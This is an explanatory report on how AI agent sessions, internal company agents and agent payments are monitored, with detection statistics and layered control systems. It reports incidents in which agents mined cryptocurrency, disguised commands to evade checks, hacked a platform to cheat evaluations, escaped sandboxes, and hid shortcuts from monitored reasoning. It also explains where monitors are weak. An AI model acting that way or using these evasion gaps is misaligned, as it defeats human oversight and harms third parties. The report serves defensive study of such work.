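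It would not flag the kettle session, because the agent took the most common path of looking up the orders, checking the rules, issuing a refund and telling the customer. The only error was in the details of the refund call.

A model that looks back only one step can also accept sequences that make no sense as a whole. In Beznosov's example, a model trained on "how is it going?" and "the sky is blue" accepts "how is blue" because each pair of words has occurred before. Looking back further helps, but requires much more data. An agent with ten tools can produce 1,000 different sequences of three calls and 100,000 of five, and most of the longer ones will never appear in the training data, even if they are legitimate.

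Some detectors also examine each tool's inputs and outputs. *TraceAegis* (2025) does this with records from a gateway, so it doesn't need the agent's instructions or reasoning. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that TraceAegis has an F1 (a combined score for precision and recall) above 0.94 but needs labelled templates for each scenario. Writing these templates is practical for a refund agent with three tools, but much harder for a coding agent that does something different every day.

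Omissions are hard for any detector of this kind to catch. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that leaving something out barely changes the structure of a run, which still consists of ordinary text and tool use. An agent that doesn't tell a customer about a return deadline produces the same sequence of steps as one that does.

Harm can also be spread over several sessions that each look harmless. One scenario in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) has 24 sessions with an agent that manages computer systems, and only four of the user's messages contain parts of the attack. A detector that reads all the sessions together can find the attack. At the shop, this would mean checking sessions grouped by customer or payment card, as well as one at a time.

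### A monitor model that scores the session

A monitor model can read the customer's message and judge whether the agent's actions fit it. The shop might ask the model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that the agent did something the customer hadn't asked for, and send an alert when the score exceeds 70. Lowering the threshold catches more bad sessions but also flags more harmless ones.

Only this one of the four methods could detect that the customer was complaining about a kettle, provided the shop records content.

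But showing the monitor model all of the text is risky, because the text may contain an attacker's instructions. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released, avoids this by leaving out what the tools return. It gives a model the user's request and the agent's actions, and has it judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. In the kettle session, the monitor would receive the complaint about a kettle and the refund of £240, but not the list of orders, so it could not compare the refund with the £35 the kettle cost.

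Monitor models can also fail to flag a false report of success. Researchers often measure a check by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random bad session a worse score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* cites a 2026 study by Advani that tested five monitor models, with five ways of instructing them, on runs where an agent wrongly appeared to have succeeded. The runs came from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks similar to the shop's own, and no combination had an AUROC above 0.65.

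### How well detectors do in tests

Training a detector on labelled examples helps when later sessions resemble them. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took correct agent runs, altered one step in each, and had a language model write what would have followed. This gave them 63,484 runs, half of them faulty. A small model trained on these runs caught 82% of the faulty ones with 83% precision, while models without this training caught 28% to 70%. The trained model identified both the faulty step and the type of error less often, in 54% of cases.

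Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models don't solve the problem, but they compared models with only 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The best current models are far larger, so the conclusion may not apply to them.

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses errors that arose naturally as teams of agents worked through escape rooms made of maths, coding and planning puzzles. Since every puzzle had a known answer, a program could label each step as right or wrong. Five language models produced 5,200 traces. Depending on the model, between 8% and 30% of the failed steps occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved, so checking only the puzzle's result would have missed them.

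Ma and colleagues then tested 25 detection methods. The methods depended heavily on labelled examples, and their performance varied with the model that ran the agents. They had particular trouble with errors in long chains of reasoning and with the first error in a series. An operator that changes its agent's model may therefore need to retest its detector and perhaps collect new labelled examples.

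Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested how detectors of hijacked agents perform when the agent's tools or the source of the data change, in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They used two public sets of sessions, and some of the sessions contained prompt injections. AgentDrift has 12,536 sessions written by a language model, and AgentDojo has recorded runs of several commercial models.

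Researchers hid the tool names from detectors trained on AgentDrift to imitate an agent whose tools were all new. The false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% for a simple statistical detector, and from 4.5% to 74% for a small neural network that read the tool calls in order. Detectors can therefore mistake a new but legitimate task for a problem. Hiding some tool names at random during training was a partial remedy, keeping the network's false-alarm rate between 5% and 7%.

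Detectors did worse when the data changed. Those trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing on AgentDojo, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. One that read the full text had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, apparently because it had learned the wording typical of each kind of artificial session. Liu and colleagues had more success with a type of task their detector had never seen, but they had made all of their faulty runs by the same method. Buyers should test a detector on their own sessions before trusting a published score.

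AlignmentCheck, which needs no training on either set, reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. That score may be somewhat inflated, since Meta had also evaluated it on AgentDojo, but it still suggests that checking whether an action serves the user's request generalizes to new agents better than learned patterns do.

### Why most alerts are false

The shop can't work out from these scores alone how many of its alerts will be true, because precision also depends on how rare bad sessions are. Suppose only 10 of the shop's 10,000 daily sessions are bad, instead of the 50 in the earlier example, and a check has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. It flags 9 of the bad sessions and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only 9 of its roughly 109 alerts are true, a precision of about 8%.

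In general, if p is the share of sessions that are bad, R is recall and F is the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

When p is small, reducing the false-alarm rate F improves precision far more than increasing recall R. Raising the shop's recall from 90% to 100% would increase its precision only from 8% to 9%, while cutting its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would increase precision from 8% to 47%.

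People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied it to computer security, using the example of a small network with a million log records and two break-ins a day, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. Axelsson concluded that such systems are limited more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognise attacks. The break-in figures were assumptions, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare event.

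Abbasi and colleagues found the same effect with agents. Their simple statistical detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise 12 false alerts for every true one. If one in a thousand were hijacked, as in the shop's example, only 1 in 250 alerts would be true. AlignmentCheck did better when it ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, flagging 88% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions and 3.8% of the harmless ones. But at the shop's rate, only about 2% of its alerts would be true.

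Published tests often hide the problem because they contain so many bad sessions. In 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. Accuracy, the share of all sessions that a check classifies correctly, can also mislead. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies of up to 98% in detecting faults such as loops and missing details. At the shop, a check that never sent an alert would be 99.9% accurate while missing every bad session.

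False alarms also add up within a session. AlignmentCheck examines every step and flags the whole session if any step looks wrong. If a check has a 1% false-alarm rate per step and its errors are independent, it will flag about 7% of harmless seven-step sessions and about 87% of harmless 200-step coding sessions. Operators therefore need to know whether a quoted false-alarm rate applies to steps or to sessions.

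### Adding a second check

The shop can run a second, more careful check on the 109 flagged sessions. If this check has 90% recall, a 5% false-alarm rate, and errors independent of the first check's, it keeps about 8 of the 9 bad sessions and 5 of the 100 harmless ones. Precision rises from 8% to about 62%. Recall falls from 90% to 81% (0.9 × 0.9), because both checks now have to catch a bad session.

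The checks' errors may not be independent. If one check flags a harmless session, perhaps because an angry customer mentions fraud, the next may flag it too. The table shows what happens if the second check still keeps about 8 bad sessions but wrongly flags more of the harmless ones that the first check flagged.

| Share of the 100 false alarms that the second check repeats | False alerts left | Precision |
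|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 5 | 62% |
| 50% | 50 | 14% |
| 100% | 100 | 7.5% |

In the last case, the second check makes the alerts worse, because it removes a true alert and no false ones. Overall recall stays at 90% if both checks miss the same bad session and falls to 80% if they miss different ones.

Bad sessions that both checks miss matter more when the shop sends an alert if either check flags a session. If each check catches 90% of bad sessions and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. If they miss the same sessions, they miss 10%, as many as one check alone.

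A check that uses a different model can still make the same errors. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck on a Llama model and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and compared the sessions they flagged. Cohen's kappa was 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some of that agreement comes from both models being right, so kappa does not measure shared errors directly. A second check that uses different evidence is more likely to be independent. For example, the shop could compare each refund with the item the customer sent back.

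Uber's system checks more than 10,000 sessions a day in two stages. A quick model screens every session, and a second model investigates the suspicious ones, with access to the source code of tools, company policies and descriptions of known attacks. Li and colleagues tested the system on 302 tasks, of which 42 were malicious. It caught 28 attacks and raised no false alarms, while three other detectors caught between 8 and 17 attacks and raised 30 to 40 false alarms. Removing the first stage increased recall from 67% to about 80%, because the second stage caught attacks that the first had been discarding, but it also led to two false alarms and raised costs by 29%.

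No false alarms in 260 harmless tasks is a good result, but the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 100 false alarms a day at Uber's volume. In actual use, 49% of the alerts that reached Uber's analysts were false. Another 34% flagged real problems, most often exposed credentials, and 17% flagged real but harmless activity, mainly by Uber's own security testers.

A precision of 34% to 51% is much better than the shop's 8%, though this may be partly because credential leaks are fairly common. Many of the false alarms came from long, complex sessions, such as analyzing large codebases, which could easily cause errors in both stages. Nobody knows the system's recall in daily use, because analysts label only the sessions it flags. AI companies also use several layers of monitoring on their internal agents and face the same trade-off.

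### How Alibaba's team noticed ROME mining cryptocurrency

Sometimes the first alert comes from a system that wasn't designed for agents. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, an agent for programming and other multi-step tasks. The first warning of a problem came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall rather than the team's charts of training progress. The firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach parts of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

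The team initially suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured server or an outside attacker. But the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs. The researchers then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with their records of the agent's activity. The suspicious traffic coincided with sessions in which ROME was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed that ROME had started the actions itself. These actions were neither requested in its tasks nor needed to complete them. The mining diverted processors from training and increased the team's costs.

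ROME, the agent in Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), was still in training, though the headline could suggest a deployed product. The firewall could show that something was wrong on the servers, but not that an agent was responsible. The team could establish that ROME was responsible only because it had kept time-stamped records of the agent's tool calls.

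## How do AI companies monitor their own agents, and how fast can they stop them?

OpenAI and Anthropic have built monitors specifically for the agents they run themselves, whereas the firewall that exposed ROME's cryptocurrency mining was not designed to detect agents. The companies' agents write code, do research, and take part in training and testing new models. The monitors are separate from the safeguards on the companies' products. These agents have far more freedom than the shop's refund agent, and in one group of security tests that Anthropic investigated, single runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

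### One model reading nearly every session

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system in which its strongest model at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read 99.9% of the activity of its internal coding agents. The monitor received everything the agent had seen and done, including tool calls, their results and the written reasoning, whereas AlignmentCheck leaves out tool results. OpenAI's system sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes.

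According to AINews, a news site about AI, the system had reviewed tens of millions of sessions and caught everything that employees had reported independently, as well as cases that no employee had reported. Matching employee reports is a fairly easy test, because employees mostly report what they can see. An agent that hid its actions well would not appear in their reports, so the result is weak evidence of how much concealed behaviour the system catches.

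The monitor found agents that disguised commands to get them past other checks, called more copies of the model to get around a restriction, and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI attributed this to excessive eagerness to finish the task. The company had found no sabotage, scheming (secretly pursuing another goal) or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

Some cases were hard to classify from the record alone, and a person still had to decide how worrying they were. In one session, an automated program sent an agent hundreds of requests for the time. The agent eventually began replying with commands that seemed meant for another AI, including one to delete a folder of access keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack, while some readers of its account thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop.

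The 0.1% of activity that the monitor did not read came mainly from custom or local setups. If the same share of sessions went unread, that would be 10,000 in every ten million. These sessions are not a random sample, because an unusual setup may also lack the usual restrictions.

A more basic worry is that the strongest model was often checking sessions run by a copy of itself. The monitor may make the same mistakes as the agent, and if models ever began to deceive their operators deliberately, it might not report its copy. An OpenAI researcher acknowledged the risk of collusion but argued that a strong monitor was still the best choice, because most of the misbehaviour came from agents being too fixated on completing the task. OpenAI also had different monitors, including older models, read each session. Older models are less likely to collude with a new one, but they may understand less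 of what it is doing.

### From one monitor to several layers

By October 2026, OpenAI had replaced this arrangement with the layers described in its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Each layer passes suspicious cases to the next.

| Layer | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Activation probes | All monitored activity |
| Model-based reviewer | Activity that the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the rest |
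| Investigative agent | Cases that still look suspicious after the review |
| Automated investigation | Cases that need a fuller inquiry |
| Human response | Cases that may require someone to intervene |

Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes each token. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind calculates a weighted sum:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

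Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, and w₁ to wₙ and b are numbers learned from labelled examples. Training sets these numbers so that misbehaviour scores high and ordinary work scores low. The model already computes the activations, so a probe needs very little extra compute and can check every token as the model produces it.

Probes can detect reward hacking, for example, which means getting a high score in a way that a task's designers did not intend, such as finding the answer key. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), researchers at Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining the inside of models, found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and built probes to detect it in real time.

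Probes have become more attractive because written reasoning has become less reliable for monitoring. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests, it could avoid incriminating itself in its reasoning and evade internal monitors on sabotage tasks. A probe doesn't depend on what the model writes, but it learns from examples, so it may miss kinds of misbehaviour missing from its training, as the detectors in tests by Abbasi and colleagues did when the data changed.

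Customers who rent a model normally can't build such probes, because the provider doesn't give them access to the model's activations. The shop would have to rely on the provider for this layer of monitoring or use a model whose weights it can download.

The new design also means that a capable model reads less of the activity. In March, GPT-5.4 Thinking read almost everything. In the layered system, a session that the probes miss has only a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the model-based reviewer. Uber's lightweight first stage missed some attacks in the same way. OpenAI's change is an improvement if the probes catch behaviour that a reader of text would miss, or if the savings let the company monitor activity that it previously left out. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

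The 5% sample raises recall only slightly. If the probes flag 80% of bad sessions, the reviewer receives those plus 5% of the remaining 20%, for a total of 81%. The sample is more useful for estimating how many bad sessions the probes miss. If the reviewer finds three in the sample, there are probably about 60 among all the unflagged sessions, since the sample covers one-twentieth of them. With so few cases, the true number could be from about 12 to 175, or higher if the reviewer misses some too.

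A fault that keeps recurring will eventually appear in the sample, and has a 95% chance of doing so by its 59th occurrence. Sampling is therefore likely to catch small, frequent faults, but it may miss a serious fault that happens only once.

Each extra layer can discard real incidents. If each of the four automated layers independently forwards 95% of the real incidents it receives, about 81% reach a person.

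### How OpenAI tests the layers

OpenAI tests its monitors by running them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal activity, and having people try to defeat the system (red-teaming).

OpenAI measures recall on recorded incidents separately for each level of urgency. This is better than one overall figure because a monitor could catch hundreds of minor rule-breaking sessions and miss the few that needed immediate action. But recorded incidents are only the ones somebody noticed. If the incidents that are hardest for people to notice are also the hardest for a monitor to catch, recall on recorded incidents will overstate the monitor's overall recall. Audits of current activity can partly correct for this because they may find incidents nobody had noticed.

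OpenAI also compared three models as monitors. The results of such a comparison depend partly on the prompt. A prompt that engineers have tuned for one model over several months may suit that model better than another, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the other model is a worse monitor.

Another test replayed the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goodfire describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the platform in July 2026 to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. The replay is a useful test because each agent's session contains only part of the attack. But the people improving the monitors already knew about this attack, so a good result would not show that the monitors could catch a different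 one.

People outside an AI company can test for weaknesses that its own staff have not thought of. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) argues that independent evaluators should work inside AI companies and check specific claims about their monitors, including whether the monitors cover every internal use of agents, whether they would detect a model running outside the company's control, and whether they can be trusted. Even a monitor with excellent recall can't flag problems in sessions it never receives, and good coverage and recall are of little use if the monitor conceals what it finds. The proposal builds on a pilot at OpenAI.

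In an earlier exercise of this kind, Rein and Kaufman found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, before the company had finished expanding it (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affect its production safeguards, but METR had not checked this when Bot Mutiny published *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

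### Anthropic's monitor that blocks actions

OpenAI's layers detect problems so that somebody can respond, while Anthropic has added a monitor that acts before anyone has read the session. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that monitors models during tests of their hacking skills. It looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the sandbox (the isolated computing environment where a test runs) and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

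Anthropic built the classifier after finding that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during such tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

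The company paused its tests of hacking skills while it added the new measures. It also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, then put a modified classifier into those training environments. It extended its offline monitoring, which reviews sessions after they end, to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. For the agents that work most independently, it uses either a sandbox or the classifiers from Claude Code's auto mode, which block dangerous actions.

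Anthropic now asks outside organisations, too, to continuously monitor any unreleased models they test with reduced safeguards. The monitor should be given the scope of the exercise and should track the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. These practices don't apply to ordinary customers.

Blocking is the only response that can prevent the first harmful action, but a classifier that ends a task by mistake may throw away a day's work, whereas an analyst can dismiss an unnecessary alert in a minute. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per tool call would stop about 18% of harmless 200-call sessions if the errors were independent. It therefore makes sense to let a classifier block a few clearly defined actions, such as an attempt to escape the sandbox, and to send vaguer suspicions to a slower review.

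### Testing the monitors on real incidents

Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the break-ins. It first disclosed three incidents and later found a fourth, which it has examined less closely. The table covers new monitors for internal use and the safeguards from customer products, which Anthropic had deliberately left off during the tests.

| Monitor | Where Anthropic uses it | Result |
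|---|---|---|
| Live blocking monitors | Internal | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Offline monitors that read the reasoning | Internal | Missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |
| Claude Fable 5's classifiers for cyberattacks | Customer products | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
| Auto mode classifiers | Customer products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two of the three |

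The offline monitors missed the incident that most concerned Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and 15 systems installed it. The model's reasoning contained repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor treated these statements as true and therefore assessed the actions as doing no real harm.

Written reasoning can therefore mislead a monitor even when the agent does not try to hide its actions. The session contained everything needed to recognise the attack, but also an explanation that made it seem harmless. One possible remedy is a second monitor that sees the tool calls and results without the reasoning. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the tool results in isolation were much more likely to recognise a real system. Another possible remedy is to compare the agent's account with evidence from outside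 the session, such as a firewall's record of the addresses the agent reached.

The good results call for some caution. Blocking two of three incidents is compatible with a long-run success rate from about 9% to 99%, and even three out of three is compatible with a rate as low as 29%. Anthropic also built its new internal monitors after the first incidents had come to light, so one would expect them to catch at least those incidents. The miss is more informative because it revealed a specific weakness in a monitor designed to catch this kind of recklessness.

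### Training agents without teaching them to hide

If the penalty for misbehaviour found during training depends on what the model writes in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving out the incriminating part.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It also reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so.

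Anthropic similarly found that several errors in its training software had caused a fraction of runs to train on the model's reasoning, and it has since added technical measures to make this less likely. It also modified the classifier in its training environments to avoid giving the model a reason to evade monitoring.

An Anthropic experiment shows how bad habits learned in training can affect monitoring later. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated tests, the model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree in the security simulations it ran for comparison. Fixing faulty training tasks can therefore make monitoring easier, because fewer agents will have learned to try to evade it.

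### The incident of 20 September 2026

Fast detection is of limited use if nobody can stop the agent. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring detected a problem quickly, but the agent remained active for hours.

| Event | Time since the previous event | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| The monitoring system flags the activity | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 15 minutes |
| Review of the alert | 3 minutes | Up to 18 minutes |
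| The activity stops | 2.5 hours | Up to 2 hours 48 minutes |

Nearly nine-tenths of the total came after the review. At one tool call every ten seconds, an agent can make about 110 calls in 18 minutes and about 1,000 in 2 hours 48 minutes. A better monitor could have shortened only the 18-minute period.

Ruiz reported in the 28 September newsletter *Did OpenAI lose control?* that OpenAI also took a much broader step that month, pausing training for a second time after agents escaped a sandbox and probed government websites. Pausing training can stop a problem from recurring while engineers look for the cause, but it interrupts a lot of harmless work. A company that can stop a single job quickly has less need to pause training.

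Reviewers who work quickly can also reach the wrong conclusion. When automated monitors at Anthropic flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers dismissed some warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. The company is tightening its rules for dismissing warnings. A target for review speed could make this problem worse if it encourages reviewers to dismiss complicated warnings.

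### How Control Room stops a job

OpenAI's tool for stopping its internal agents is Control Room, a central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research infrastructure. As OpenAI's *Control Room* explains, this includes the agents that run during training and evaluation, as well as data processing. The process has four steps:

1. Each job has an identifier, so that staff can tell which activity belongs to it.
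2. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the system checks whether that job still has permission to run.
3. If a monitor raises an alert and staff decide to intervene, they stop or pause the job through Control Room.
4. The job loses its permission, and the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds of the decision.

The check takes place outside the agent, at the point where it calls the model. The agent can't choose another action without new output from the model, so staff don't have to rely on the agent to obey a stop instruction or find every machine on which it has started a program.

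The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to intervene, not from the harmful action or the alert. If detection and review took as long as they did on 20 September and staff decided immediately, the total would be just under 19 minutes. If staff spent two hours discussing whether to interrupt an important training run, Control Room would reduce the total time very little. Companies can shorten that discussion by agreeing in advance which alerts justify an immediate stop and who may order one.

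Control Room also fails closed, so models stop producing output if the system goes down. An agent that disabled it would therefore lose access to its model, rather than carry on unobserved as it could after disabling an ordinary monitor.

When a system fails closed, every outage stops legitimate work. A system available 99.9% of the time would still halt all dependent research for almost nine hours a year. OpenAI says it built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail.

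Stopping the model may not stop everything the agent has started. A program it launched may keep running, and a file it uploaded stays where it is. An agent that gained access to another company's model could also continue, because its requests would no longer pass through OpenAI's check. Responders may need to block network connections and cancel access keys as well.

Control Room covers research, so it does not provide an emergency stop for ChatGPT or for agents that businesses build on OpenAI's models. The shop would need its own switch. A switch that took 35 seconds would be too slow to prevent a mistaken refund that takes ten seconds, but it would limit the damage from a fault that affected every session. With 10,000 sessions spread evenly over the day, about four would begin in 35 seconds, compared with nearly 1,200 in 2 hours 48 minutes.

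### Incidents that came to light months later

These response times apply only when a monitor detects the problem. In several cases, nobody discovered the incident until long after the agent had finished.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But a false accusation that detectives took seriously could have affected an innocent person long before Anthropic knew its model was responsible.

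Some of the break-ins took even longer to find. Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident in July. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The search left out a group of tests in which Claude also turned out to have had access. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. A much wider search later found no others as severe.

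The January incident went unnoticed partly because the search did not include its transcript. A better monitor model would not have helped, since it can judge only the sessions it receives. People believed the test environments were closed, which made the tests dangerous and also made the company's list of tests with internet access wrong. It is safer to check network records for outside connections than to rely on how someone meant to configure the test.

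Reviewing only a sample of runs makes such delays more likely. In one of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same target in four runs. A random 5% sample would have had about a 19% chance of including at least one of them.

To find an old incident, a company also needs to have kept the logs. Anthropic found the January incident more than six months after it happened. An operator that kept its logs for only six months, the general minimum under the EU AI Act for high-risk systems, could have deleted the evidence by then.

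## How are an agent's payments and trades monitored?

When an agent spends money, the merchant, the payment company and the bank each keep a record, so the operator can check the agent's trace against records that the operator's own software did not produce. Any of the three can also block the payment, but each sees only part of what happened.

### One purchase, from instruction to settlement

Suppose the customer with the broken kettle asks a shopping agent to buy a particular new one as soon as it costs less than $40. The agent uses the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google launched in September 2025. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describe how such a purchase works when the customer is away from the screen:

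1. The agent repeats the request back to the customer, who confirms it, for instance with a fingerprint, on a screen that no language model controls. This creates two signed authorisations, called open mandates. One sets conditions for the purchase, and the other sets conditions for the payment, such as the budget and which card to use.
2. The price drops to $36, and the merchant sends the agent a signed checkout listing the item and price.
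3. The agent prepares a final version of each mandate for this checkout, called a closed mandate, and signs it with its own key.
4. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, a company such as a digital wallet that holds the customer's card details. The provider checks the payment against the customer's conditions and releases a payment credential.
5. The agent gives the merchant this credential and the purchase mandates. The merchant checks that the order meets the conditions and asks its payment processor to collect the money.
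6. The processor checks that the credential covers this checkout, then sends the payment through the card network to the customer's bank, which approves or declines it.
7. The merchant and processor issue signed receipts. The money usually moves between the banks later.

A customer who is present sees the final checkout and approves it directly.

| Party | What it can see | What it may not see |
|---|---|---|
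| Customer | The request, the conditions and the receipt | The agent's searches and reasoning |
| Agent's operator | The whole session, if its trace records content | The bank's reasons for declining a payment |
| Merchant | The items, the price and the relevant conditions | The conversation with the agent |
| Credential provider and card network | The amount, the payment method and a hash of the checkout | The items |
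| Bank | The amount, the merchant and perhaps a signal that an agent took part | The items and the original request |

Ordinary card payments don't include the customer's conditions. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that merchants, banks and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a customer authorised an agent to do. Without a scheme like AP2, the bank would see a $36 payment to a kitchen shop but not the customer's $40 limit.

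### What the signatures prove

Only the holder of a secret key can produce a given digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. AP2 combines signatures with a hash of the merchant's checkout, and both closed mandates contain this hash. If the merchant swapped the $36 kettle for a $240 coffee machine, the checkout's hash would no longer match the one in the mandates.

The hash also lets the card network confirm which checkout a payment belongs to without learning what the customer bought. AP2 requires the merchant's signature on the checkout to include a random element, which makes it harder to identify a purchase by hashing likely purchases and looking for a match.

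AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so each company must run its checks in ordinary code, even if it uses a language model to communicate with the agent.

In a dispute, investigators can collect the mandates and receipts, recompute the hashes and confirm that they all refer to the same purchase. These checks show what the customer authorised and what each company accepted, but not whether the agent understood the customer. If the customer asked only for "a kettle under $40" and the agent bought a toy kettle for $12, every signature would still be valid.

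AP2 also forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has received a rejection of the previous attempt. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the agent is the party AP2 trusts least. Two merchants that each received one order would probably not notice the reuse. A credential provider that handled both payments could notice, but only if it counted how often the mandate was used.

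### Visa, Mastercard and stablecoins

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly deals with identity. An approved agent signs its requests to a merchant's website, so the merchant can tell it apart from an unwanted bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent, which helps the bank recognise that agent's payments. *Agentic Commerce Protocols* (Moraru, 2026) compares both with AP2 and two other protocols, one from OpenAI and Stripe and the other from Google and Shopify.

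Mastercard and Google also developed Verifiable Intent, which records what the customer authorised and works with AP2. A signature reveals a change to the record but can't prevent one, so "tamper-evident" would be more accurate than Google's description of it as a "tamper-proof" log.

Agents can also pay with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. In the x402 protocol, a server answers a request with a price, the agent's wallet signs a transfer, and the server delivers what the agent asked for. The transfer appears on a blockchain, usually a public one, where anyone can see the amount and the two wallet addresses but not what the agent bought. Usually no bank can decline or reverse the payment, so checks before payment matter more. AP2's documentation includes a sample purchase that uses x402.

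No common standard had emerged by late 2026. More than 60 firms backed AP2 at its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, but that is little indication of how many purchases use it. Google has since released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the customer is absent, and donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for logging in. A FIDO working group chaired by people from Mastercard and Visa is basing specifications on AP2 and Verifiable Intent.

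EMVCo, the body that manages technical standards for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for agents' card payments. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reported in September that the three companies were trying to make their systems work together. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. An operator may therefore have to combine several kinds of payment record for the next few years.

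### Fraud models built for human shoppers

Banks and payment companies use fraud models, which use past payments to estimate how likely a new one is to be fraudulent. Most of those past payments came from people, who tend to browse for a while, type at human speed and use a familiar phone. A shopping agent may go straight to the checkout at 4 am from a data centre. Criminals who test stolen cards with automated programs can behave in much the same way, so a fraud model may block a purchase the customer wanted.

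A model that learns to treat fast, automated purchases as normal may accept a fraudulent one from a hijacked agent, because the agent, the card and the connection are all genuine.

AP2's documentation predicts that without common data about agents, companies will face higher costs and approve fewer payments, but it gives no measurements. There seem to be no good public figures on how often banks wrongly decline agents' purchases. The nearest evidence comes from the tests by Abbasi and colleagues, in which detectors of hijacked agents raised far more false alarms when the tools were unfamiliar. Fraud models could plausibly make the same kind of error, but the effect may be much larger or smaller.

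One remedy is to tell the bank that an agent is involved, so the bank can compare the purchase with other agents' purchases. AP2 allows merchants and processors to attach such a signal. An agent that types a card number into a website might not send one.

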